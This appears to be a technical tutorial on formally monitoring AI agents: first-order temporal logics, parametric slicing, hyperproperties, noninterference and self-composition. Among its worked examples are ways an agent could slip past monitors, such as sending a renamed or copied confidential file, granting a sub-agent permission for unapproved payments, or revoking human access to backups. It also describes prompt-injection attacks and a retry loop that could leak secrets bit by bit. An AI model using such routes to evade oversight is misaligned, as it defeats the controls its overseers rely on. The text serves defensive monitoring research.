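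The gas-burner rule also concerns a proportion, but it is a safety property because it applies to every interval of at least 60 seconds. You can cut any longer interval into equal pieces of between 60 and 120 seconds. If gas leaks for at most one twentieth of each piece, it leaks for at most one twentieth of the whole, so a monitor needs only the last 120 seconds of data. The firm could likewise limit average spending over every period of at least 30 days.

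Discounting also makes an infinite sum easier to monitor. Suppose spending on day k counts with weight 0.9ᵏ, and the agent can spend at most 20,000 euros a day. Spending from day 50 onwards can add at most about 1,031 euros to the discounted total, so the monitor can set increasingly tight upper and lower bounds on the final value. Boker and colleagues prove that discounted sums are both safe and co-safe, and Henzinger and colleagues show that a monitor with finitely many states can approximate such quantities as closely as desired. But discounting is a poor fit for harm that builds up slowly, because 20,000 euros spent on day 100 counts as only about 53 cents.

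## Rules about objects the agent creates as it runs

A manager approves supplier A, and the office agent then pays supplier B. This run satisfies the rule "no payment before an approval", G(pay → O approve), because the atoms `pay` and `approve` don't include the supplier.

For a fixed list of suppliers, the firm can give each one its own atoms and write G(pay_A → O approve_A), G(pay_B → O approve_B) and so on. This doesn't work once the agent can add suppliers itself. Any LTL formula mentions only finitely many atoms, so there are always two possible suppliers, X and Y, that it doesn't mention. The formula then has the same truth value whether the agent pays X or Y after X is approved, although only the payment to Y breaks the rule. Files, accounts and sub-agents (agents that the agent starts to do part of its work) raise the same problem.

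The remedy is to let atoms carry data:

G ∀s. (pay(s) → O approve(s)).

The original rule accepts the trace approve(A), pay(A), approve(B), pay(C), approve(C), pay(B). The new rule rejects it at event 4, where the agent pays C before anyone has approved C.

### One small monitor for each object

One approach splits the trace into slices and checks each slice against a rule that contains no data. Roşu and Chen (2011) call this *parametric trace slicing* in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*. A *binding* assigns values to variables, such as s = A. The slice for a binding keeps the events whose values all belong to that binding, and drops their data. The slices for A and B are both "approve, pay", and the slice for C is "pay, approve". The trace satisfies the rule if every slice satisfies ¬pay W approve, so this trace fails because pay comes before approve in C's slice.

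An event without data, such as `newday`, belongs to every slice. "Previously" now refers to the previous event in the slice. The stricter rule from the first section, which requires each payment to have its own approval, therefore applies to each supplier separately, so a payment to B doesn't use up A's approval.

A monitor doesn't have to build the slices. Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, describes a simple algorithm that stores one state per binding and starts with only the empty binding. For each new event, it goes through the stored bindings from largest to smallest:

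- If a binding already contains all the event's values, the algorithm advances that binding's state.
- If the event is compatible with a binding but adds a value, the algorithm creates the combined binding, unless it exists already. The new binding starts with a copy of the old one's state, which the algorithm then advances.

At event 4, the algorithm has no binding for C, so it copies the state of the empty binding, in which no approval has occurred. The payment then moves this copy to a failure state.

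Copying matters most when no single event contains all the values. Suppose the agent must not pay an invoice if the supplier's bank details have changed since the supplier submitted it. The events, in order, are submit(A, 1), submit(A, 2), pay(1), change(A) and pay(2). The slice for supplier A and invoice 1 is "submit, pay, change", which follows the rule. The slice for supplier A and invoice 2 is "submit, change, pay", which breaks it, even though pay(2) doesn't contain A.

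Roşu and Chen's method works with any formalism for the small monitors, but all the variables must come at the front of the rule. It can't directly express the rule that for every payment request, some manager other than the requester must approve it, because "some manager" comes inside the rule. *Quantified event automata*, which Reger helped to develop, relax this restriction with extra variables that play no part in slicing. An automaton can store the requester's name in one of these and compare it with the approver's.

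### A table for each part of the formula

The other approach evaluates the first-order formula itself. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, build MFOTL formulas from

- facts r(t₁, …, tₙ) and comparisons t = t′ and t < t′, where each t is a variable or a constant,
- ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and ∃x. φ, and
- the operators X_I, Y_I, U_I and S_I, each with a time interval I.

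Whether a formula is true depends on the trace, the position i and a *valuation*, which gives each free variable a value. A fact is true at i if event i contains it, and one event can contain several facts. ∃x. φ is true if φ is true for at least one value of x in the *domain*, the set of all possible values. ∀x. φ abbreviates ¬∃x. ¬φ. The temporal operators work as in MTL, except that "since" and "until" here include the current event. The valuation stays the same as the operators move along the trace, so pay(s) and approve(s) concern the same supplier.

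*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, which searches for violations. A violation of the approval rule is a value of s that satisfies pay(s) ∧ ¬O approve(s). At each event, MonPoly computes a table of the values that satisfy each part of the formula, starting with the smallest parts.

| Event | Slicing: state for each supplier | O approve(s) | pay(s) ∧ ¬O approve(s) |
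|---|---|---|---|
| 1. approve(A) | A approved | A | empty |
| 2. pay(A) | A approved | A | empty |
| 3. approve(B) | A, B approved | A, B | empty |
| 4. pay(C) | A, B approved; **C failed** | A, B | **C** |
| 5. approve(C) | A, B approved; C failed | A, B, C | empty |
| 6. pay(B) | A, B approved; C failed | A, B, C | empty |

If approvals expire after 30 days, each row of the "once" table also needs an age. The monitor adds new approvals with age 0, increases the ages as time passes, and deletes rows that reach 30 days. For a bounded future operator, it waits until the time window has passed before it evaluates the formula.

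VeriMon handles the same kind of formula, and its developers used a proof assistant to show that its output matches the definition of the logic. In *SoK*, a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) stress that such a proof doesn't show that the log is true or complete. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, MonPoly, VeriMon and a third monitor, DejaVu, flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attack chains.

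### Formulas with infinitely many answers

The formula ¬approve(s) is true of every string that isn't the name of a supplier being approved, so its table would be infinite. In pay(s) ∧ ¬O approve(s), the monitor can handle the negation by starting with the finite table of payments and removing the rows for suppliers that have been approved. MonPoly accepts a negated part with free variables only in the forms φ ∧ ¬ψ, ¬ψ S_I φ and ¬ψ U_I φ, where φ can supply a finite set of candidates.

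Some other formulas work once they are rewritten. Suppose the firm wants to find payments to suppliers that were missing from its approved list at some point in the past week, written pay(s) ∧ O_I ¬listed(s). The table for the second part is infinite, although only the suppliers being paid now matter. The firm can instead write pay(s) ∧ O_I(¬listed(s) ∧ F_I pay(s)), following a pattern from Basin and colleagues. The added condition doesn't change the answers, because the current payment is always in the future of the earlier event, but it limits the inner table to suppliers that the agent pays.

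An infinite table can also be a symptom of a wrong quantifier. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu consider the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. They first write

G ∀r ∀m. (publish(r) → F[0,6] approve(m, r)).

MonPoly can't monitor the first formula, because if nobody approves a report, every possible value of m is an answer. The user is told to search instead for publish(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r). This is presented as a rewriting of the same rule, but it changes the meaning. The first formula requires every possible m to approve the report, while the second requires only one, as the policy intended.

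DejaVu avoids infinite tables by using binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent sets of bit strings. It gives each new value a binary code, such as 000 for A, 001 for B and 010 for C, and reserves 111 for all values that have not yet appeared. After event 4, the suppliers without an approval are those whose code is neither 000 nor 001. This set includes C and every supplier yet to appear, but its diagram is small. A new supplier gets an unused code, which already gives the same result as 111 in every stored diagram.

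DejaVu took about 4 to 20 microseconds per event on three rules without time bounds in the benchmarks of *Reelay* (2026), a newer monitor that uses the same method for such rules. DejaVu also encodes time bounds in the diagrams, which takes a lot of computation when the bounds are large, and it timed out on both benchmarks with time bounds.

Basin and colleagues' 2008 method can also represent infinite tables, by storing each as a finite automaton that recognizes its rows. This removes the restrictions on negation, but the later MonPoly paper describes the approach as significantly slower.

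### All possible values, or only those seen so far

The approval rule means the same thing whether s ranges over all possible suppliers or only those in the trace, because the implication is automatically true for any supplier the agent isn't paying. Several logics build a guard like this payment condition into their quantifiers. In *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022), every quantified variable must appear in a fact next to the quantifier. *AgentLTL* extracts a finite set of values from the trace and checks the formula for each one. In *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), Bauer, Küster and Vegliach restrict quantifiers to values in the current event. They acknowledge that their logic can't express rules about, for example, all phone numbers that are *not* in a contact list.

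Without a guard, the two readings can give different results. The formula ∀s. O approve(s), "Every supplier has been approved", is always false if s ranges over all strings. If s ranges only over suppliers seen so far, the formula is true after event 3, false after event 4 and true again after event 5.

The difference matters for permissions. Suppose that after event 6 the agent starts a sub-agent and permits it to pay anyone. The firm requires permissions to cover only approved suppliers, written ∀s. (permitted(s) → O approve(s)). A check over the suppliers seen so far passes, because A, B and C all have approvals. The sub-agent can then pay D without breaking its permission, although nobody has approved D. A check over all possible suppliers fails as soon as the agent grants the permission. An automaton or a decision diagram can represent the set of all possible suppliers, but an ordinary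 table can't.

If the domain is small and known, treating it as infinite loses information. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) gives the example of the answer "neither a nor b", which must mean c if the only possible values are a, b and c.

A formula is *domain independent* if its answer doesn't depend on which unseen values exist. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach note that no algorithm can recognize all such formulas. Monitors that store finite tables therefore check a formula's syntax instead, and these checks also reject some domain-independent formulas.

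### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can determine, for every first-order temporal formula, whether any trace satisfies it. Bauer and colleagues prove this for their logic by translating each sentence of ordinary first-order logic into a temporal formula that is satisfiable exactly when the sentence has a finite model. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether such a model exists. So the firm can't have a general test for contradictions among its rules.

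They also prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a finite trace is a bad prefix, because the answer depends on every possible continuation. Felli and colleagues found the same obstacle for rules that compare numbers at different steps.

Evaluating a formula on a given finite trace is much easier. The trace has finitely many events, and guarded quantifiers leave only finitely many values to try. A program can try them one at a time and reuse its memory, so it needs only a polynomial amount, though it may take a long time on complicated formulas.

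MonPoly avoids the undecidable problem by accepting only rules of the form G φ in which every future operator inside φ has a time limit. It finds every violation of such a rule, but not always as early as possible. For example, suppose the firm must pay an invoice within ten days and forbids payments after a freeze. If a freeze begins while the invoice is unpaid, a violation is already unavoidable, but MonPoly reports it only when the ten days are over. Some first-order safety properties can't be written in this form, although every safety property in LTL can be written as G followed by a formula about the past.

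### How much memory the objects take

Any exact monitor for the approval rule needs memory that grows with the number of suppliers. With n suppliers, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of approved suppliers. Any two of these sets differ in at least one supplier, which the agent may pay in one case but not in the other. The monitor must therefore distinguish all 2ⁿ sets, which takes at least n bits.

Basin and colleagues prove that the number of rows their table-based monitor stores is at most polynomial in the number of different values seen so far, however long the run. The proof assumes that only a limited number of events can share a timestamp. The tables can still be large. With 1,000 managers and 1,000 suppliers, a table of which managers have approved which suppliers could have a million rows.

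With v variables and m values, slicing produces at most (m + 1)ᵛ bindings, because each variable has one of the m values or none. Reger's worst-case estimate, which is exponential in the length of the trace, is therefore too pessimistic for a rule with a fixed number of variables. Three variables and 1,000 values still allow about a billion bindings, although Reger expects far fewer in practice.

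Monitors for Java programs save memory by deleting the state they keep for any object that the program can no longer reach. Their memory use depends on the number of live objects rather than the number ever created. But an agent can type an old supplier's name at any time, so the firm has to define when an object's life ends. It could give every supplier an identifier that it never reuses and log when it closes the supplier's account for good.

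Without the ban on reuse, a new supplier could inherit an old supplier's approval. Reger reports such a clash in real logs that identified objects by a hash code.

Time limits also reduce how much the monitor must store. If approvals expire after 30 days, it needs to keep only the suppliers approved in that period. For very large logs, engineers can divide the work by data value. In a study with Google, Basin and others split logs of more than 26 billion events into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice separately.

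### Copies and chains of sub-agents

Suppose a rule forbids the agent from sending confidential files outside the firm, and we write it as G ∀f. (send(f) → ¬O confidential(f)). The agent copies the confidential file `payroll` to a new file called `notes` and sends `notes`. The formula is still true, because nobody has marked `notes` as confidential. Renaming the file can have the same effect. Permanent identifiers solve the renaming problem, but they don't solve copying, because a copy gets a new identifier.

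If the log records copy(f, g), the firm can also forbid sending g when g is a copy of a confidential file f. The agent could still send a copy of g, and extending the rule to each further copy requires another variable in the formula.

Delegation creates the same kind of chain. A manager authorizes the agent to make payments, the agent passes this authority to sub-agent 1, and sub-agent 1 passes it to sub-agent 2. The firm wants every payer's authority to trace back to a manager, however long the chain. By a classical theorem, no first-order formula can express, for graphs of every size, that one point is reachable from another. MFOTL has the same limit because a single event can contain all the delegations. The temporal operators then have no earlier or later delegations to use, and the rule is an ordinary reachability question.

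A recursive definition solves the problem for delegations that happen one after another:

auth(x) ↔ authorize(x) ∨ Y auth(x) ∨ ∃y. (delegate(y, x) ∧ Y auth(y))

This means x has authority if a manager grants it now, if x had it at the previous event, or if someone who had it at the previous event passes it to x now. In the example, the table for `auth` first contains the agent, then gains sub-agent 1 and later sub-agent 2. The table has one column no matter how long the chain becomes. The same method can track copies of confidential files.

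Standard MFOTL has no recursive definitions, but VeriMon supports them if they refer back only to earlier events. The definition of `auth` meets this condition because Y precedes every use of `auth` on the right-hand side. Because of this condition, the definition recognizes only the first of two links in a chain if the log records both in the same event, which can happen when an agent works in parallel.

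Withdrawing authority is harder, because if a manager removes sub-agent 1 from the table, sub-agent 2 stays in it. To remove every sub-agent further down the chain, the monitor also has to store whose authority depends on whose, and the number of such pairs can grow with the square of the number of sub-agents. The firm could instead attach the ID number of the manager's original approval to every delegation. Checking or cancelling that number would then be enough, as long as sub-agents can't alter or invent it.

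### "Every file created must later be deleted"

The rule that every file the agent creates must eventually be deleted, G ∀f. (create(f) → F delete(f)), is a liveness property, like the receipt rule. MonPoly rejects it because F has no time limit. For a finished log, Basin and colleagues suggest adding a time limit longer than the log, but warn that the new formula is not equivalent in general. By default, MonPoly also adds a final event far in the future and assumes that nothing happens between the end of the log and that event. With a 30-day limit, it would therefore report a violation for a file that the agent created the day before the log ended and had not yet deleted.

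Slicing offers another way to detect violations. Reger considers a similar rule, that a program must close every file it opens, and adds an event marking when the program can no longer reach the file. If the file is still open then, the violation is certain. For the office agent, a comparable event would be the shutdown of a sub-agent whose temporary files only it could delete.

Even if the agent obeys the rule for every file, the number of files can grow without limit. Suppose that every hour it creates two files and deletes the oldest one. It eventually deletes each file, but after a year 8,760 files remain. A deadline for each deletion doesn't set a fixed limit either, because the agent can create any number of files before the first deadline. To limit how many files exist at once, the firm needs a rule that counts them, for example with the aggregation operators from the previous section.

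## Hyperproperties: rules that relate several runs

The firm has recorded in a confidential plan whether it will cut staff next spring. Its landlord asks how long the firm wants to renew the office lease for, and the office agent, which has read the plan, replies.

| Run | Plan | Landlord's question | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | staff cuts | how long? | one year |
| 2 | no cuts | how long? | five years |

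Either reply would be reasonable on its own. But if these are the agent's only possible runs, the landlord can work out the plan from the reply.

### Noninterference

The agent breaks a rule called *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for computers with several users. A group of users does not interfere with user u if deleting the group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output u sees afterward. In one of their examples, a file doesn't exist at the start. If the commands for creating and changing it don't interfere with u, the system must always report to u that the file doesn't exist, whatever the other users have done.

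For agents, comparing two runs directly is easier. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) defines noninterference as the rule that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, even if their secrets differ. Runs 1 and 2 break this rule.

Noninterference is not a trace property. Suppose there were a trace property P that contained all of a system's traces exactly when the system leaks nothing. An agent that always replies "one year" leaks nothing, so all its traces, including run 1, are in P. An agent that always replies "five years" leaks nothing either, so run 2 is also in P. The leaking agent has only runs 1 and 2, so all its traces would be in P, which contradicts the assumption.

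A monitor that reads one log therefore can't enforce noninterference exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a confidential file. That ban is a safety property, but it would stop the agent from answering the landlord at all.

### Sets of sets of traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set T of all its possible traces. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if T is one of its members. Every trace property P has a matching hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

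Safety and liveness extend to hyperproperties if we replace the single finite trace in their definitions with a finite set of finite traces. Let M be such a set, and write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in the set T.

- H is a *safety hyperproperty* (or *hypersafety*) if every T outside H has some M ≤ T such that every T′ with M ≤ T′ is also outside H.
- H is *k-safety* if, in addition, M never needs more than k traces.
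- H is a *liveness hyperproperty* (or *hyperliveness*) if for every M there is a T′ in H with M ≤ T′.

The form of noninterference that compares two runs is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because the beginnings of runs 1 and 2, up to the reply, are enough to prove a violation whatever else the system can do. Ordinary safety properties correspond to 1-safety.

Some rules need a larger k. Suppose the firm splits a master password into five parts, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and requires that the agent's possible runs never reveal all five between them. If the agent emails a different part to an outsider in each of five runs, all five runs are needed to show the violation. Clarkson and Schneider also consider the same rule for secrets with any number of parts. That general rule is hypersafety, but it isn't k-safety for any k.

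The password rule resembles the daily spending limit, but the password rule concerns *possible* runs. The agent breaks it even if only one of the five runs ever happens. To limit what the agent reveals over sessions that actually happen, the firm can join the sessions into one trace and apply a trace property to it.

Clarkson and Schneider's example of hyperliveness is a requirement that the average response time over all runs be at most one second. Suppose one run has 10 replies that take 5 seconds each, and another has 90 replies that take half a second each. The slow run alone exceeds the limit, but all 100 replies together average 0.95 seconds. Whether the slow run is acceptable depends on the other run, so the requirement is not a trace property. It is hyperliveness because a system can make up for any finite set of slow runs with another run with enough quick replies. By contrast, a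 one-second limit on the average within *each* run is a trace property.

Their formula collects the response times in a set, so it would give an average of 2.75 seconds here unless each entry had its own label, as with the sums over withdrawals. A set of runs also doesn't show how often each run occurs, unless the traces record probabilities.

Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider prove this with topology, but the four-step proof for trace properties also works if finite sets of finite traces replace single finite traces. One of their examples is a medical records system that must keep records confidential, which is hypersafety, and must eventually notify patients whenever someone opens their records, which is liveness.

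### HyperLTL

An LTL formula describes one trace at a time. HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), adds variables π, π′ and so on that stand for whole traces. Its grammar is

ψ ::= ∀π. ψ | ∃π. ψ | φ

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The atom a_π means that a is true on trace π. All quantifiers come at the front, and LTL is the special case with a single ∀π. In the table below, T is the system's set of traces and Π assigns a trace to each variable. Π[π ↦ t] is the same assignment except that it maps π to t, and Πⁱ removes the first i positions from every assigned trace.

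| Formula | True for Π when |
|---|---|
| ∀π. ψ | ψ is true for Π[π ↦ t] for every t in T |
| ∃π. ψ | ψ is true for Π[π ↦ t] for some t in T |
| a_π | a is true at the first position of the trace Π(π) |
| X φ | φ is true for Π¹ |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true for Πⁱ for some i ≥ 0, and φ is true for Πʲ for every j < i |

Let in_π = in_π′ mean that the two traces have the same public inputs at the current position, and let out_π = out_π′ mean the same for public outputs. Noninterference is then

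∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′).

The outputs must agree for as long as the public inputs have agreed. This is a form of *observational determinism*, which requires the system to look deterministic to the outsider. Clarkson and colleagues compare the public inputs only at the start, which suits programs that receive all their inputs then.

The wording matters for agents that hold conversations. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* gives a version that requires two runs to have equal outputs throughout only if their public inputs are equal throughout. The landlord will probably answer "one year" and "five years" differently. If so, the public inputs of runs 1 and 2 differ after the replies, and this version accepts the pair.

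HyperLTL also steps through all traces together, one position at a time. If the agent makes one extra tool call in run 1, its reply comes one position later than in run 2, and the runs count as different even if the two replies are identical. That is correct if the landlord can measure the delay. Otherwise, the formula should compare only runs whose public events line up. Clarkson and colleagues do this by letting the system pause at any step and comparing only the versions of two runs in which public changes happen at the same positions.

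### Agents that choose at random

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so an agent can answer the same question differently in two runs even if it has never seen a secret. Such an agent violates observational determinism.

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) illustrates this with a conference paper review system. Reviewers may see the reviews and decisions only for the papers assigned to them. Noninterference holds if the editor always follows a paper's most favourable review, but fails if the editor can freely choose which of that paper's reviews to follow, even though the editor uses nothing secret.

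*Generalized noninterference* allows this kind of free choice:

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G(secret_π″ = secret_π ∧ public_π″ = public_π′)

The formula requires that for any two runs, some third run combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and public outputs of the other. An outsider can then never rule out a secret. The editor who chooses freely satisfies the rule, but an editor who also draws on the reviews of other papers breaks it. Macedo and Pacheco's tool confirmed these results for up to three reviewers and three papers.

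An agent that picks the lease length at random has four possible runs, one for each combination of plan and reply, so it satisfies the rule. The agent with only runs 1 and 2 breaks the rule because neither run combines staff cuts with a five-year reply.

Observing finitely many finite runs can never show that a system violates generalized noninterference. If the firm records 1,000 runs and never sees staff cuts together with "five years", a run with both may still be possible. Any finite set of observed beginnings is compatible with a system that can produce every trace, and such a system satisfies the rule, so the rule is hyperliveness. A violation consists of two runs and the absence of any suitable third run, and only an analysis of the whole system can establish that absence.

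Generalized noninterference also places no limits on probabilities. Suppose the agent replies "one year" in 99 per cent of runs with staff cuts and in 1 per cent of runs without them. All four combinations of plan and reply remain possible, so the rule holds, yet the landlord can guess the plan correctly 99 per cent of the time. *Probabilistic* noninterference prevents this by requiring each public behaviour to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

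Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a probabilistic version for every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that generate and run code. Their theorem is *termination-insensitive*, so it ignores what an outsider learns from whether a run finishes. This exception is common, and the leak it allows is usually small because one unfinished run reveals about one bit. Garby and colleagues show how the leak can grow in CaMeL, a defence that tracks where an agent's data comes from and blocks forbidden uses. Whether CaMeL blocks a run can depend on a secret, and CaMeL retries blocked runs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. An attacker could use the loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

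### Removing runs can create a leak

If all of a system's traces satisfy a trace property, they still do after someone removes some of them. Hyperproperties can lack this guarantee.

The firm adds a sensible gatekeeper to the agent that picks the length of the lease at random. The gatekeeper enforces a safety property by blocking five-year offers when the plan contains staff cuts, and the agent then offers one year. This removes one of the four runs. A landlord who hears "five years" now knows that there will be no cuts, so the gatekeeper has caused a leak and the system no longer satisfies generalized noninterference.

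Setting a language model to always choose its most likely output also removes runs. The agent that favoured one reply in 99 per cent of cases would then have only runs 1 and 2.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a system satisfies a safety hyperproperty, it still does after losing some of its runs. Any finite evidence that the smaller system violates the property would also be evidence against the original system, which contains the same runs. An agent that satisfies observational determinism will therefore still satisfy it after developers restrict the agent further, although few agents that choose at random satisfy it to begin with.

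### Declassification

Strict noninterference would forbid most useful assistants. Suppose a supplier asks whether the director can meet on Friday. The agent has to check the director's private calendar, and its answer should depend on what it finds there.

*Declassification* allows selected facts about a secret to influence the output. If the atom `free` means that the director is free on Friday, the relaxed rule is

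∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′ ∨ free_π ≠ free_π′).

The replies may now differ if the director is free in only one of the two runs. If the director is busy in both, the replies must match, even if the appointment is with a dentist in one run and with a company that wants to buy the firm in the other. Clarkson and colleagues give a similar formula for a password checker, which may reveal whether a guess is correct but nothing else about the password.

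Access control can't make this distinction, because it only decides whether the agent may open the calendar. *MNC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between agents, makes the same point about an agent that is allowed to read a private record but sends more of it than the next task requires.

Noninterference also applies to attacks on agents if "untrusted" replaces "secret". An attacker's email must then not affect which payments the agent makes. The strict version again forbids too much, because the agent needs an outside invoice to know what to pay. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the corresponding exception, *endorsement*, which lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

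Strict rules can make an agent less useful. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in an agent's data, Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness. Their own agent was as useful as CaMeL with those checks turned off, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Their language has an explicit command for endorsement, so a reviewer can find every exception in the code. They also prove that endorsing data does not weaken the guarantee about secrets.

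A declassification policy can specify what information is released, who may release it, and where and when they may do so. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, ties each permission to a particular agent, recipient and content, and lets the agent use it only once. The paper does not claim that the system guarantees noninterference.

Because it is difficult to list in advance everything a task may reveal, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the agent with a reference version of the task. If two runs of the agent with the same attacker actions reveal a difference between two secrets, the reference task must also have two runs that reveal a difference between those secrets. The definition covers infinite runs as well as completed ones, since otherwise an agent in an endless conversation would pass automatically. The comparison covers every input the reference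 task could receive, so it doesn't limit how much the agent reveals in a single session.

Permitted answers can also reveal forbidden information when combined. If the supplier asks about every day of the year, the agent's answers will reveal the director's availability for the whole year. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left this problem aside, and dealing with it requires a measure of how much information leaks.

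### "A human can always still undo this"

Suppose the agent may delete a file only if a human can always restore it. Let `intact` mean that the file exists. The LTL formula `G F intact` is too strong because it requires someone to actually restore the file after every deletion, while the rule only requires that someone could.

Branching-time logics such as CTL* can express this. They add the quantifiers A ("on every path from here") and E ("on some path from here"), where a path is a possible continuation of the run. The rule becomes A G E F intact, which means that at every point of every run, some continuation leads to an intact file.

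It is also a "for all, there exists" hyperproperty. For every trace t in T and every position i, there must be a trace t′ in T that agrees with t up to i and on which the file is intact at i or later. The choice of t′ can depend on i. In HyperLTL, all trace quantifiers must come first, so with the prefix ∀π. ∃π′ a single π′ must work for every position of π. HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced together with HyperLTL, lifts this restriction and allows ∀π. G ∃π′. F intact_π′, where π′ branches off from π at the current position.

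The undo rule is a hyperliveness property, so it can't be refuted from logs. Removing runs can break it. If the agent revokes the human's access to the backups, the remaining runs may all look harmless, but none of them restores a deleted file.

The hyperproperty works only if traces record everything that affects the options. Suppose the log shows only whether the file exists. In system A, a human can restore a deleted file at any time. System B is the same, except that a deletion sometimes also destroys the backup. Both systems produce the same set of logs, in which someone restores a deleted file after some delay or never does. No hyperproperty of these logs can distinguish the two systems, even though A G E F intact is true of A and false of B. If the log also records whether the backup exists, the hyperproperty rejects B. The firm could then use the simpler rule G(intact ∨ backup), a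 safety property, provided that a human can always restore a file from an existing backup.

All these formulas require only that some continuation restores the file, not that the human can restore it without the agent's cooperation. Expressing that stronger condition requires a logic that describes strategies.

CTL* can't replace HyperLTL either, because each new path quantifier discards the path chosen before it. Finkbeiner gives a short proof that no CTL* formula expresses observational determinism. If one did, it would be true of every deterministic system, including, for each number i, a system with a single run in which the output a occurs only at step i. Because the formula has only finitely many parts, two of these systems must have exactly the same parts true after the first step. If those two systems are joined at their starting point, the formula is still true, but the combined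 system has two runs with different outputs, so it isn't deterministic.

### What an observer knows

Secrecy rules can also refer directly to knowledge. In LTL with a knowledge operator, K_A φ is true at position i of a run if φ is true at position i of every run that has looked the same to observer A so far. "The landlord never knows that cuts are planned" is written G ¬K_landlord cuts. Like the undo rule, this formula requires another run at each position. Cuts must not be planned at that position in the other run, but up to then the two runs only have to look the same to the landlord.

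Many secrecy rules have versions in both logics, but neither logic contains the other. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, prove this with an example in each direction:

- Suppose the firm wants at least one hour in which the agent makes no payment in *any* run, so that it can service the payment system. An observer who sees nothing but a clock would know that no payment happens then, so the rule is F K_∅ ¬pay. HyperLTL can't express it, because the same hour has to work for an unlimited number of runs, and a formula can name only a fixed number.
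- HyperLTL can require two runs that differ at one position and agree at every later one. The knowledge logic can't, because it has no way to follow two particular runs side by side.

Clarkson and colleagues had concluded that HyperLTL contains the knowledge logic. Finkbeiner explains that this is true under their original definition, which lets formulas use atoms that don't occur in the system. Bozzelli and colleagues also define a logic that contains both, by extending HyperCTL* with past operators and a quantifier over all runs from the start.

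## Detecting violations that no single run shows

Finding the leak in the office agent's replies to the landlord requires comparing a run in which the firm plans staff cuts with one in which it doesn't. An analyst can do this in advance with a model of the agent, or a monitor can do it later with recorded runs.

### Two copies side by side

*Self-composition* reduces a property of two runs of a system to a property of a single run. It runs two copies of the system side by side, labels each atom with the number of its copy, and records both copies in one trace. The noninterference formula ∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′) then becomes the LTL formula (out₁ = out₂) W (in₁ ≠ in₂).

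| Position | Copy 1 (staff cuts) | Copy 2 (no cuts) | in₁ = in₂ | out₁ = out₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | landlord asks how long | landlord asks how long | true | true |
| 2 | agent replies "one year" | agent replies "five years" | true | **false** |

The outputs differ while the public inputs still agree, so the formula is false and the combined trace is an ordinary bad prefix. A formula with k universal quantifiers needs k copies.

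*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes MCHyper, a tool that does this for hardware. MCHyper joins k copies of a circuit to a small circuit that recognizes violations, then passes the result to an ordinary model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite model. Two copies of a system with a million states can have a trillion combined states. By the usual measures of complexity, though, checking such a formula is no harder than checking an LTL formula.

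For language-model agents, the main obstacle is the lack of an adequate model of the agent to compose with itself. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose code always sends whatever text the language model supplies. In a harmless version, the skill's written instructions prescribe a fixed template for that text, and in a malicious version they ask the language model to copy a login credential. Both versions have the same code, so composing the code with itself can't tell them apart.

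### The cost of "there exists"

Generalized noninterference requires that for any two runs, there must be a third run with the secrets of one and the public events of the other. Self-composition alone can't check this, because the checker has to find that third run.

The general algorithm turns the formula into an automaton and removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. It treats ∀π. φ as ¬∃π. ¬φ, and negating an automaton can make it exponentially larger. The computation needed therefore rises steeply with each switch between ∀ and ∃.

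| Switches between ∀ and ∃ | Example | Memory, in the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| none | observational determinism | logarithmic, for a machine that can guess |
| one | generalized noninterference | polynomial |
| two | ∀π. ∃π′. ∀π″ | exponential |
| three | ∀π. ∃π′. ∀π″. ∃π‴ | doubly exponential |

These bounds apply to models with loops. A finite collection of logs forms a tree, and checking any fixed HyperLTL formula on a tree takes only logarithmic memory. But the collection may not include every run of the system, so generalized noninterference still can't be refuted from logs.

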